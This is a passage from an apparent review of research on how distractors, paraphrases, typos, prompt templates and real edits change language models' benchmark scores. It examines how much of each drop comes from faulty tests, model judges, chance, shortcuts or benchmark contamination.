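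$$\frac{1}{(1-p)\,a + p\,b}.$$

In the few parts of Llama-3.1-8B that respond most to the passage with the answer, the researchers found that a hard distractor draws about 340 times as much attention as an easy one. When 10% of the distractors are hard, they get about 97% of the attention given to distractors, so adding the other 90% can't make the distraction much worse.

This explains the direction of the curve better than its size. With a ratio of 340, even 1% of hard passages should leave the right passage with less than a quarter of its former attention, yet Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by only 1.5 points at that level. The model must be able to find the answer with far less attention on the right passage than it gives that passage in a clean text.

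The total amount of text also mattered. Gao and colleagues shortened a text of 131,000 tokens step by step, once by removing hard passages and once by removing random ones. Accuracy rose by almost the same amount either way until the text was down to 47,000 tokens. Removing hard passages raised accuracy more only at the last step, when almost no hard passages were left. Some of the loss from random documents in *Lost in the Noise* may therefore be due to length, since that study added documents to the question without comparing them with other text of the same length.

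### Is the added text really irrelevant?

Readers of an exam question may reasonably assume that every fact in it matters. If a problem about eggs mentions that four are brown, a careful pupil might wonder whether the question is only about the others. A model that uses an added fact may be following this convention too, and the expected answer depends on knowing that the tester has broken it. A wrong answer of this kind shows that the model misjudged the tester's intention, not that it is unable to reason.

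The objection's strength depends on the subject. Suppose students must work out what price a firm should charge, and the problem mentions that the firm paid two million dollars for its factory last year. Economists teach that money already spent should not affect the price, so recognising that the fact is irrelevant is part of the skill an examiner wants to test. The objection is stronger for the brown eggs, because pupils can't use any rule of arithmetic to work out what the writer meant by mentioning them.

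Akimitsu required each red herring to look relevant without changing the verified answer or the solution method. To keep the problems out of training data, he shares them only with researchers who ask, so a reader of the paper cannot judge the passages. The study also has no results for human solvers, which would help show whether the passages mislead a reasonable reader.

Among the strongest models, the same 60 red herrings lowered one model's score by 2 points and another's by 23. If the passages had changed the correct answer to many of the problems, every strong model should have lost heavily. Some lost almost nothing, which suggests that most problems could still be solved as intended. The other models may still have been making a sensible assumption about why the passage was there.

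The objection is weakest for the random text in *Lost in the Noise*. Nobody would expect a stranger's conversation to contain a fact needed for a mathematics problem, yet adding random text lowered every model's average score by at least 5 points. For hard negatives, Lee and colleagues used a language model to check that each generated text left the correct answer unchanged and did not reveal it, and they discarded 2.7% of the examples. But they also describe the texts added to the science questions as "conflicting". A document that contradicts a textbook is relevant to a question about its subject, and a user who supplies one may want the model to consider it. The losses such texts cause therefore show which source a model trusts rather than whether it can ignore irrelevant material.

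The convention hardly applies to Gao and colleagues' inputs, because people expect many search results to be useless. Their weak point is the filter, which removed passages that contained an accepted answer but did not look for passages that supported a different, equally defensible one. If a question asks who won a championship without giving the year, a hard passage about another season could lead a model to a reasonable answer that would be marked wrong. This would make the hard passages seem more harmful than they are, but it is unlikely to account for losses of 14 to 35 points.

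### Does it help to warn the model?

Explicitly warning models that some facts may be irrelevant could show whether they can't ignore irrelevant text or reasonably assume it matters. If a model recovers after the warning, it was probably making that assumption. If it still fails, the assumption isn't the reason. Neither Akimitsu nor Gao and colleagues tried such a warning. The economics test asked the models for an explanation but didn't hint that a passage might be useless.

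Lee and colleagues came closest, with a prompting style meant to help a model find and use the relevant parts of a large collection of text. They tried it on three models with each of the three kinds of distractor and report that it rarely helped. Their largest gain, 128%, again results from using the harmonic mean. It was for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with hard negatives, whose average on the six tests of question answering and reasoning went from 19.8 to 19.6. Across all nine combinations of model and distractor, the change in this average ranged from a loss of 6.2 points to a gain of 2.4, and in seven of them it was at most slightly more than one point.

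Even the 2.4-point gain for Qwen3-30B with hard negatives is hard to trust. The paper reports this model's six-test average without the special prompt twice, as 36.4 in its comparison of models and as 45.2 in the baseline for the remedies. It doesn't explain this difference of about 9 points, which is larger than any effect of the prompt.

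## How much of a measured drop comes from the test itself?

A drop in accuracy after a perturbation can come from the test rather than the model. The perturbation may have changed the question's meaning, or the scoring may have rejected a correct answer because of its form. The changed text may be unlike anything people write, and some answers would have changed by chance even if the tester had repeated the same question. Researchers who consider sensitivity to wording a real weakness have a reply to each of these objections.

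### Checking that the meaning survived

The most direct check is to ask people whether the two versions mean the same thing. This is slow, so large studies often use programs instead. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, searched for rewordings that make a model contradict the documents it has to answer from. Like Faghih and colleagues, they accepted a rewording only if it and the original question implied each other, and a language model made that decision. A one-way check could pass a rewording that had gained or lost a detail.

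This check is impractical for attack programs that try thousands of candidates. During the search, those programs only require the two questions to have similar sentence vectors, and Sharma and colleagues apply the strict check to the results. Chiang and Lee found that a sentence encoder can rate opposites as highly as synonyms, so the search filter is weak. Another attack program has a language model write the rewordings, with instructions that suggest adding ambiguity and subtle hints. An ambiguous version of a clear question no longer has quite the same meaning, so the test relies heavily on the judge to reject such rewordings.

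The language model that judged Tran's pairs of texts found that the meaning stayed the same, on average, in 67% of the changes that the *perturber* library treats as harmless and in 15% of those meant to alter the content. So it could tell the two groups apart, but it judged that about a third of the supposedly harmless changes did not preserve the meaning. These rates are rough because the 313 pairs came from only six short texts.

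The judge, Llama-3.3-70B, also made mistakes. It gave low marks to changes such as look-alike letters and missing vowels, although a human reader would recover the original text. It may misread strange spellings for the same reasons as the models under test. Elsewhere it may have been too lenient. It accepted a pair in which a text beginning "What is the capital of France" became one beginning "Why did the capital of France", though Tran prints only the first few words of each, and the rest may restore the meaning.

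The share of perturbations that fail a check varies widely with how carefully they are made. It was 26% for Tran's word changes, 22% for Gan and Ng's computer-written paraphrases, and 2 to 8% for Faghih and colleagues' heavily filtered paraphrases.

### Why a few bad questions matter

Even if only a few percent of rewordings change a question's meaning, they can account for much of a measured drop. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions correctly, and a rewording accidentally changes the meaning of 40 of them. The model answers the changed questions sensibly, but the scoring still uses the old answers and marks all 40 wrong. Suppose the rewording also misleads the model on 5% of the other 960, or 48 questions. The measured drop is then 88 answers, and 45% of it comes from the test, although a check of a random sample would find the meaning intact in about 96% of cases.

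An adversarial search makes this worse because it looks for whatever makes the answer wrong. If 5% of the candidates that pass the check have in fact changed their meaning, and the search tries 20 independent candidates per question, it will come across at least one of them for

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

of the questions.

A more informative check therefore looks at the failures instead of a sample of all the perturbations, and has people answer the changed question instead of comparing two versions. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2026) did both in *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise*. They gave reading models Wikipedia passages that later editors had revised, and collected 210 cases in which a revision had turned a right answer into a wrong one. Two people then answered the questions from the revised passages alone, and a third settled their disagreements. Their final answers were correct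 in 86% of the cases. In 26 of the 29 others, the passage contained no answer, and people might have missed that in the original passage too.

The researchers gave people the same task on 800 altered examples that GPT-3.5 had failed, covering 16 kinds of artificial change. Adding a distractor, splitting words in two, and inserting words with similar vectors caused especially large drops in models' scores. People also did poorly on the examples from these three changes, so the largest drops came from some of the least trustworthy tests.

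Changed meaning can't explain every failure, though. Tran shows cases in which a doubled space or a typo made a model get a school science question wrong, and a doubled space doesn't change a question's meaning. He picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

### Right answers in the wrong form

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 *templates*, the standard text that surrounds each question. The templates differed in their instructions, how they asked for the answer, and whether they labelled the options with letters or numbers. The questions stayed the same, so the study gives little direct evidence about typos, synonyms or paraphrases in a question.

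The researchers scored the answers in two ways. The conventional method used fixed rules, such as comparing the probabilities of the options or matching the answer against the reference. In the other method, the model wrote its answer and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether it matched the reference.

On ARC-Challenge, the hard part of the school science benchmark, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under the fixed rule ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. An accuracy of 25% is what guessing among four options would give, and no one would believe that a model able to score 90% loses all its knowledge of science when the instructions change. With the model judge, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but 12 scores with that range must have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points. The range was probably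 1.7.)

Fixed rules also made the ranking of models depend on the template. The second and third columns of the table give the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means that both templates rank the models in the same order. Each row compares the same models under both kinds of scoring. For the last column, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

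| Benchmark | Fixed rules | Model judge | Same mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | – | 0.81 | 88% |

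The scoring rules for MATH treat equal formulas as the same answer, and they gave rankings as stable as the model judge's. So only crude rules cause the problem, which also affects tests that change the question. In the synonym test on SQuAD, for example, exact match fell more than twice as far as the score that gives credit for similar meaning.

The last column weakens the paper's conclusion. Even with people marking the answers, 27% of the questions got a right answer under some templates and a wrong one under others. On GPQA Diamond, nearly half did. Hua and colleagues describe the templates' effect on correctness as minimal, but that is true only of average accuracy, where gains and losses cancel. SimpleQA's 88% probably makes the model look more reliable than it is, because SimpleQA is hard and a question the model always gets wrong counts as stable.

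### The judge's own sensitivity

Replacing fixed rules with a model judge helps only if the judge is stable. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 language models as judges on 880 items. Each judge received an item with two instructions that made the same request in different words, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" It also received each instruction a second time, unchanged. The effect of wording is the judge's agreement between the two wordings minus its agreement when the same wording is repeated.

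| Task | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | −18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | −5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two replies | −4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | −3.4 points |

Models from the same company tend to react alike, so 25 judges provide less evidence than 25 independent ones would. After allowing for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could establish an effect of more than 2 points only for coherence and truth. Much of the effect on coherence came from the five-point scale. When they merged the ratings into "high" and "low", the loss shrank from 18.1 points to 7.4.

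Bellibatlu and colleagues see their result as a reply to *Flaw or Artifact?*, because a judge that hides the tested model's sensitivity to wording may introduce its own. The reply has limited force because Hua and colleagues gave their judge essentially the same instruction for every template of a benchmark. The judge's reaction to that instruction would raise or lower all 12 scores together without making them look more alike. Their judge also had the reference answer, which makes marking easier than deciding unaided whether a statement is true. *JudgeSense* does show that an accuracy figure from a model judge depends partly on how the tester phrased the marking instruction.

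No independent rater checked that the paired instructions in *JudgeSense* mean the same thing. Mismatches are a risk, as an earlier version had to be withdrawn because one instruction reversed the meaning of the answers. In that version, a judge that followed both instructions correctly would have seemed unstable.

### Passages that real editors changed

People rarely misspell a quarter of their words or write sentences like AddSent's, and in *NoiseQA* BERT lost far fewer points when people retyped the text than when a program added typos. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, used Wikipedia's revision histories to test reading models on changes that people really make. (*Beyond Static Synthetic Noise* is a later version of the same project.) They looked for SQuAD passages that an editor had later modified, took the next version as the perturbed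 passage, and kept it if the reference answers still occurred in it.

F1 fell only slightly for the 16 BERT-type models, by at most 1.0% of its value on the original SQuAD and at most 1.5% on SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions whose answers are not in the passage. The often-quoted maximum of 3.06% applies only to the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0.

The 2026 version also applied artificial changes to SQuAD passages. The table shows the relative loss of F1 for two of the models.

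| Change to the passage | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| Real edit | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Letters swapped inside words | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Synonyms | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Paraphrase of the whole passage | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| Added distractor | 26.1% | 14.2% |

Each of the 16 artificial changes harmed these two models more than the real edits did. These figures do not fit the paper's remark that natural and artificial changes differ little in causing failures.

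But an edit can also be harmless because it didn't change the sentence containing the answer. The researchers compared answerable questions that every model still got right after the edit with others that at least one model then got wrong. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of the questions every model got right, but in only 34.5% of the others. The small average loss therefore doesn't show that models cope well when an edit changes the sentence containing the answer.

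The kind of edit made little difference. The researchers sorted the edits by purpose, such as correcting the style, adding content or vandalism, and found a similar mix of purposes whether the models failed after the edit, succeeded, or corrected an earlier wrong answer. The size of the edit didn't predict failure either. Corrections of style and grammar were involved in more than 40% of the failures, mainly because they often change the sentence containing the answer. In one case of vandalism, someone changed "World War II" to "World War V" in a passage on Jacksonville. The question was what the city suffered from after World War I, which the passage doesn't say. Two models recognised this before the edit but answered "rapid urban sprawl" after it.

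### The larger losses of generative models

For generative models, the same project reports losses of 4.4% to 28.3%. These are larger than the losses above because of how the passages were chosen. The researchers built two "challenge" sets from questions on which BERT-type models had failed. For each pair of versions, their program counted the failures in both directions and labelled the version with fewer failures the original, even if it was the later one. It then dropped every question on which no model had failed.

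Generative models were not used to select the examples, so a loss on such a set shows that they share some weaknesses with BERT, but not how often an ordinary edit misleads them. The headline relative drop of 28.3% comes from a weak model, Falcon-7B, whose score fell from 32.8 to 23.5. GPT-4o fell less, from 93.2 to 85.9 on one set and from 80.1 to 75.1 on the other.

Some of these failures are clearly model errors. One question asks which chief executive of Goldman Sachs attended the University of Chicago. Both versions of the passage name Jon Corzine, but the edited one also lists Jon Winkelreid, a former chief operating officer of the bank who now runs another firm. GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B switched their answers from Corzine to Winkelreid. The editor had unintentionally written a distractor much like those that Jia and Liang's program produces.

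On four other benchmarks, the researchers did not select for failures, and the 2026 version reports mostly small losses, including 3 to 5% on BoolQ and up to 2.4% on HotpotQA. On DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic over a passage, results ranged from a loss of 10% to a gain of 2%.

The DROP results also show how much a measured loss can depend on how the test was built. Nine generative models have DROP scores in both versions of the study, and their average loss fell from 24.8% in the 2025 version to 3.4% in the 2026 version. One of them, Falcon3-7B, went from a loss of 31.7% to a gain of 2.0%. Both versions describe the same procedure in the main text, so a change in the data or its processing presumably removed most of the drop. The later figures, which went through peer review for a conference, are more trustworthy, and the earlier ones are not good evidence that natural edits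 ruin a model's arithmetic.

### Asking the same question twice

Random variation between runs can also look like sensitivity to wording. To control for this, researchers can repeat the original question unchanged and compare how often the answer flips with how often it flips after rewording, as *One Bias Score, Two Factors* does.

In the invented example from the beginning of this report, the model answered 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. Suppose that it always gets 700 questions right and 100 wrong, and answers the other 200 as if by tossing a coin. On the first run, it gets about 100 of those 200 right. When asked again in the same words, it gets about 50 of those 100 wrong and about 50 of the other 100 right. Suppose also that rewording the questions makes the model answer 40 of the 700 incorrectly and changes nothing else.

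| | Original asked again | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that became wrong | 50 | 90 |
| Wrong answers that became right | 50 | 50 |
| Flip rate | 10% | 14% |
| Accuracy on the second run | 80% | 76% |
| Loss among the 800 answers right at first | 6.25% | 11.25% |

Only 4 points of the 14% flip rate come from the rewording. With 100 questions instead of 1,000, that would be the difference between 10 and 14 flips, which could easily be chance.

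The last row shows how much lucky guesses can matter when a study counts only the questions that were answered correctly at first, as *Hallucination-R1* does. When the original wording was run a second time with no changes, 6.25% of the answers that had been right were now wrong.

Testing several rewordings increases the effect. If the tester repeats the original wording five times, a lucky answer has a 1 in 32 chance of being right every time. About 97 of the 100 lucky answers would fail at least once, so 12% of the 800 right answers would seem fragile even though the wording never changed. In that study, 15% of GPT-5's right answers failed under at least one of five paraphrases. To interpret a figure like this, one needs to know how many right answers fail when the original question is repeated five times.

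### What the control finds in practice

Nearly all the judges in *JudgeSense* ran at temperature zero, the setting for deterministic decoding, but their agreement with themselves still ranged from 63% to 100%, depending on the judge and the task. The table shows some results for coherence ratings. Here, an agent program (software that runs a model through a series of steps) sent the items in batches of fifty.

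| Judge | Same instruction twice | Two wordings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 66.8% | 33.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.0% | 61.6% | 5.4 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, called directly | 99.8% | 79.2% | 20.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, in an agent program | 68.4% | 56.0% | 12.4 points |

Without the control, Llama and DeepSeek would seem almost equally sensitive to wording. With it, nearly all of DeepSeek's disagreement looks like noise. But the subtraction can also hide real sensitivity. If a judge gives verdict $k$ with probability $p_k$ under one wording and $q_k$ under the other, then its expected agreement across wordings, minus its average agreement with itself, is

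$$\sum_k p_k q_k - \tfrac12\Big(\sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k q_k^2\Big) = -\tfrac12\sum_k (p_k-q_k)^2.$$

A judge that always says "yes" under one wording and "no" under the other loses 100 points. A noisy judge that says "yes" 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under the other loses only 4, even though its preferred verdict also reverses. This is why Haiku seems less sensitive in the agent program, although it is less consistent there on every measure. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions where a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. They found a statistically significant effect of wording in 68 of the 87 remaining combinations of judge and task, so chance alone does not explain the sensitivity.

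Deterministic decoding makes the control less useful for a different reason. Suppose the model in the invented example has two almost equally probable answers to each of its 200 uncertain questions. It gives the same answer every time the tester repeats a question, so the control finds no flips. Any small change to the text could still make the other answer more probable, so a rewording may again produce 50 losses and 50 gains that have nothing to do with its particular words. The wrong answers still matter to users, but an extra space might have had the same effect. A second control with such a trivial edit would reveal this.

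The tester can also run the comparison backwards, starting from the answers that are right under the new wording. In the example there are 760 of these, and 50 of them (6.6%) were wrong under the original. In the forward comparison, 11.25% of the answers that were right under the original became wrong under the new wording. If both wordings were equally hard for the model, the two percentages would be about equal.

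## What do the drops show about what a model has learned and how far it can be relied on?

Some changed answers remain after a tester has ruled out altered meanings, faulty marking and chance. Researchers often take these as evidence that the model does not understand the question. They argue that anyone who understands two wordings with the same meaning would give both the same answer, so a model that answers them differently has failed to understand at least one.

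The middle step of the argument is too strong, because people who understand a text still make mistakes. Jia and Liang's crowdworkers made some even on unchanged passages. Where the argument works, it covers only one wording of one question and doesn't show what the model relied on instead of the meaning.

### Rival explanations and their predictions

A *shortcut* is a rule that gives the right answer to most questions in a dataset without using their full meaning, such as matching the question's words against the passage. A model may also have *memorised* a benchmark question together with its answer, and may not recall the answer when the question is reworded. Or the perturbation may produce *unfamiliar input*, such as a broken word or a rare phrase, with which the model has had little practice.

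| Explanation | What should do harm | What should do little harm | Rewording a question that nobody has published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Removing or imitating the clue | Any change that spares the clue, even one that destroys the meaning | Harmful if it removes the clue |
| Memorised wording | Rewording a published question | Leaving the published wording intact | Harmless |
| Unfamiliar input | Rare spellings and phrases | Rewording in common language | Harmful if the new wording is rare |

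More than one of these explanations can apply to the same model. Jia and Liang's distractors mislead models by reusing words from the question, which fits the shortcut explanation, while misspelled words cause errors partly because they reach the model as rare fragments.

The explanations also differ in what they imply about a model's understanding. A model that relies on shortcuts or memorised wording got its original answers without using the full meaning, so its clean score overstates what it understands. A drop caused by unfamiliar input doesn't imply this, since even someone who reads English well may stumble over a badly misspelled text.

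### Right answers from spoiled data

A model that relies on shortcuts should keep answering correctly when the text loses its meaning but keeps the clues those shortcuts depend on. To test this in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) trained a separate copy of BERT on each of five datasets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SQuAD 2.0, NewsQA (questions about CNN articles) and QuAC (questions that one crowdworker asked another about a Wikipedia article).

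One experiment replaced the right answers to a share of the answerable training questions with random strings of the same length from the same passages. The table gives F1 on unaltered, answerable test questions.

| Dataset | No random answers | 10% random | 50% random | 90% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 78.5 | 77.1 | 73.9 | 32.1 |
| Natural Questions | 70.6 | 68.1 | 60.5 | 19.4 |
| NewsQA | 56.3 | 50.8 | 30.2 | 2.0 |
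| TriviaQA | 46.8 | 36.6 | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| QuAC | 20.3 | 16.4 | 1.8 | 0.3 |

Sen and Saffari find the SQuAD and Natural Questions models suspiciously robust to random answers in the training data, and infer that some test questions require no reading comprehension. That may be true, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because a model could learn to read from the remaining right answers as easily as it could learn shortcuts. Random answers share no pattern, so their effects on training largely cancel out, while the effects of the right answers add up. About two thirds of SQuAD's 130,319 training questions have an answer, so more than 40,000 right answers remained when 50% were replaced, and almost 9,000 when 90% were.

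The other experiments changed the test but not the training data. These F1 scores cover all questions, including those whose passage contains no answer.

| Dataset | Unchanged | Passage sentences shuffled | Only the question's first word | No question | Filler word added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 70.5 | 22.8 | 49.5 | 69.5 |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 64.5 | 50.3 | 32.7 | 67.6 |
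| NewsQA | 60.1 | 48.2 | 26.3 | 13.4 | 54.8 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 38.7 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 56.5 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 32.4 | 22.4 | 20.2 | 31.2 |

The SQuAD model's score of 49.5 when given no question is weak evidence against the model, because about half of the test questions have no answer in the passage, and a model that always declines to answer would score about 50. The small loss from shuffled sentences is weak evidence too, since a person can also answer many SQuAD questions from a single sentence, wherever it appears in the passage.

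Natural Questions is a better case. BERT scored 50.3 when it received only "who", "when" or a similar first word, 18 points more than with no question. A crude program that returned the first person in the passage for "who", the first date for "when", and so on scored 35.9. Knowing the type of answer is therefore enough for a fair share of these questions. Sen and Saffari also found two patterns that would be expected from word matching. More of the five models answered a question correctly when it shared more of its words with the passage, but on unanswerable questions, greater overlap meant that fewer models noticed the lack of an answer.

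Putting the filler words "really", "definitely" or "actually" before the main verb, as in "Who really was the Norse leader", lowered F1 by 2.1 to 6.1 points. (The paper's text gives 2 to 5, but its results show 6.1 for SQuAD.) Unfamiliar input explains this loss better than word matching does, because every original word is still there and few training questions are likely to contain such phrases.

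Filler words in the test did slightly more harm to the SQuAD model than training with half its answers random. The filler words lowered its score on all questions from 75.6 to 69.5, a loss of 6.1 points, while the random answers lowered its score on answerable questions from 78.5 to 73.9, a loss of 4.6. The paper compares the 69.5 with the 73.9 directly, which makes the difference look like 4.4 points rather than 1.5, because the two scores cover different sets of questions.

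A shortcut can also make a model look better than it is. When Sen and Saffari negated the questions ("Who wasn't the Norse leader"), the models trained on the other four datasets kept 48 to 94% of their usual score against the old answers, so they largely ignored the negation. The SQuAD model's score fell to 2.0, as it should if the model understands "not". But 85% of SQuAD's training questions with "n't" and 89% of those with "never" were unanswerable, so the model may have learned only to decline to answer when it sees these words.

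All these models learned question answering from a single dataset and could exploit its quirks. Today's language models train on far more varied text, but Shaib and colleagues' work on sentence patterns suggests that they can learn other shortcuts.

### Questions cut to a word or two

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, removed words from questions until almost none were left. Their program estimates how much each word contributes to the model's confidence, deletes the least important one, and repeats as long as the answer stays exactly the same. It follows several possible deletions at each step to find shorter questions. They tested DrQA, which Gan and Ng also used in their paraphrase tests.

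The shortened SQuAD questions averaged 2.3 words. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to "did", and DrQA still gave the right answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", with its confidence rising from 0.78 to 0.91. People who answered the questions had an F1 score of 80.6 on the full versions and 31.7 on the shortened ones.

In another example, the passage says that the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University. The program first deleted "Broncos" from the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" because DrQA's confidence depended least on that word. The question no longer identified the team, but DrQA kept answering "Stanford University" with a confidence of about 0.9. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) reports that three other question-answering models similarly neglected important question words.

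DrQA may have used the word "Broncos" in the full question even though it still answered Stanford University when the word was deleted. It had to mark some span whatever it received, and Stanford University fits "Where did practice for the Super Bowl?" as well as any other answer. Replacing the word would be a stronger test than deleting it. If the model switched to San Jose State when asked about the Panthers, it was using the team's name.

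The high confidence is harder to justify. Feng and colleagues blame it on the training objective more than on biased datasets. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to right answers but never for showing doubt about a nonsensical question. To test this explanation, they trained DrQA further, rewarding it for spreading its probability evenly on shortened questions. The program could then cut questions only to 5.0 words on average, and the F1 of people answering the shortened questions rose to 51.6. DrQA's accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall.

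This fits the unfamiliar-input explanation, but training on questions with random words removed brought no such improvement, so the model needed training on the particular fragments on which it was overconfident.

### Has the model memorised the question?

Language models learn from huge collections of web text, which may include the benchmarks used to test them. Researchers call this overlap *contamination*. If a model recalls an answer from the exact wording of a question, paraphrasing the question should lower its score.

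Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, paraphrased 52,935 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and the hard part of ARC. GPT-4o mini rewrote each question five times, with the answer options unchanged, and 34 models answered the original and the paraphrases using deterministic decoding. Depending on the benchmark, 15 to 30% of questions received more than one answer across the six wordings.

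The researchers drew 1,000 random mixtures of wordings for each benchmark and compared each model's original score with the spread of its scores on these mixtures. On MMLU, 28 models did better on the original wording, five did about equally well and one did worse. These counts show the direction of the effect more than its size, because averages over thousands of questions vary so little between mixtures that even a small drop puts a model among the 28. The models' rankings hardly changed, with a Kendall's $\tau$ above 0.9 on every benchmark.

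The evidence that the paraphrases kept the original questions' meaning is weak. Lunardi and colleagues point out that the number of different answers to a question grows steadily as they add wordings. But adding wordings can't reduce that number, whatever the paraphrases mean.

One conjecture is that contamination explains the drops. Older benchmarks have had more time to enter training data, and more models did worse on the paraphrases of older benchmarks. But the correlation is only −0.33 over six benchmarks, which is not statistically significant, and the benchmarks differ in many ways besides age.

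A proper test needs models with known exposure. If memorised wording causes the drop, a model that has trained on the test questions should lose more under paraphrase than the same model without that training, and heavier exposure should mean a larger loss. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, made this comparison with published results from copies of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Their measure is the model's drop minus the drop of a clean model,

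$$C = \big(A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{paraphrase}}\big)_{\text{model}} - \big(A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{paraphrase}}\big)_{\text{clean}}.$$

The learning rate in the table sets how strongly each training example changes the model.

| What the model had trained on | Extra drop $C$, in points |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's ordinary training questions | −1.2 |
| Test questions, one pass | 6.2 |
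| Test questions, low learning rate | 11.4 |
| Test questions, standard setting | 18.7 |
| Test questions, high learning rate | 22.6 |
| Paraphrases of the test questions | −9.1 |

Memorised wording can therefore cause a large drop, but so can paraphrasing that makes the questions harder. On HellaSwag, even clean models, which had never seen the questions, lost about 21 points for this reason. A drop like those in Lunardi and colleagues' results is therefore not evidence of contamination until someone compares it with the drop of a clean model.

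Xiao and Cheng then looked at 47 public models, none of them recent, on four benchmarks. Only 3 of the 188 model-benchmark combinations stood out from the other models on both paraphrases and newly written questions. The largest excess was 16.4 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K. The ranking on paraphrases was almost identical to the original ranking (correlation 0.997).

The results show that few of the public models gained an advantage over the rest. The paper's title claims more than this. Because the method compares the models with one another, it can't detect contamination that they all share, so it can't show whether contamination inflated their scores.

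A stable score under paraphrase does not prove that a model is clean, either. The copies trained on paraphrased test questions also had stable scores, and only newly written questions revealed the contamination. A model may also have read a benchmark's source documents or an online discussion of it, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes, and what it learned there may not depend on how a question is worded. In *Hubble* (2025), researchers inserted test questions into the training text a known number of times. On one test, clean models scored near zero, but the exposed models scored above 50% even on questions that had never been inserted, presumably because they had learned what kind of answer was expected.

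Deliberately training a model on test questions also exposes it to them much more strongly than a stray copy on a web page does. According to *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), earlier experiments found that models benefited more from leaked questions when they were larger or saw the questions more often, but that long training on new text could cancel the benefit.

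*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares MMLU subjects rather than models. Six models lost 7.0 points on average when questions were reworded to refer to things indirectly, and 19.8 points in both law and ethics, where a scan had also found high rates of contamination. Memorisation would explain this pattern, but the samples are tiny. The scan covered 513 questions in 57 subjects, nine per subject, and the rewording test covered 100 questions in six subjects. Law questions may also depend more than others on exact terms.

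If a model relied on having memorised the answer to a question's original wording, it should fail on most paraphrases of that question. In the tests by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of GSM8K problems in their original wording and 89.7% on average over all wordings, and the other 12 models had similar drops. But when only the most frequent result for each problem counted, GPT-4.1 still solved 93.6%. The extra failures under paraphrase were therefore largely spread over problems that it still solved in most wordings, which memorisation explains poorly. Memorisation doesn't explain at all why Qwen3-8B scored 2.5 points higher on TruthfulQA on average over all wordings than on the originals.

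### Which measure should inform which decision?

For people who rely on a model, how frequently its answers change often matters more than why they change. The right way to count these changes depends on the decision those people have to make.

Mean accuracy over many wordings is the chance that a randomly chosen user gets a right answer. It is the right figure for an organisation choosing a model for many users, if all errors are about equally serious. Paraphrasing hardly changes how models rank, so scores on the original wording are usually good enough for choosing between models whose scores clearly differ. They are less useful for predicting how many answers will be right.

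Consistency is the chance that two wordings of a question lead to the same result. It matters to a user who asks again to check an answer. It also matters in places such as a benefits office, where two clients may describe the same situation in different words and are entitled to the same decision.

Worst-case accuracy is the figure to use when an opponent can choose the wording, or when a single wrong answer would be very costly.

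These measures can disagree widely. Let $a_i$ be the share of wordings under which a model answers question $i$ correctly. For wordings drawn at random and independently,

$$\text{mean accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i, \qquad \text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(a_i^2 + (1-a_i)^2\big),$$

and the share of questions with right answers under all $k$ wordings is the average of $a_i^k$. Now take two invented models. Model A answers every question correctly under 80% of wordings. Model B answers 80% of the questions correctly under every wording and the rest under none.

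| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Same result under two wordings | 68% | 100% |
| Right under all five wordings | 33% | 80% |
| Right in most of five wordings | 94% | 80% |

Model B is the safer choice if an opponent picks the wording. But asking it the same question in other words never reveals a mistake. A user who asks model A in five ways and takes the most common answer will be right 94% of the time. Real models lie between these extremes. Faghih and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen3 and found that larger models were both more accurate and more consistent. Long written reasoning improved both, although many answers still changed.

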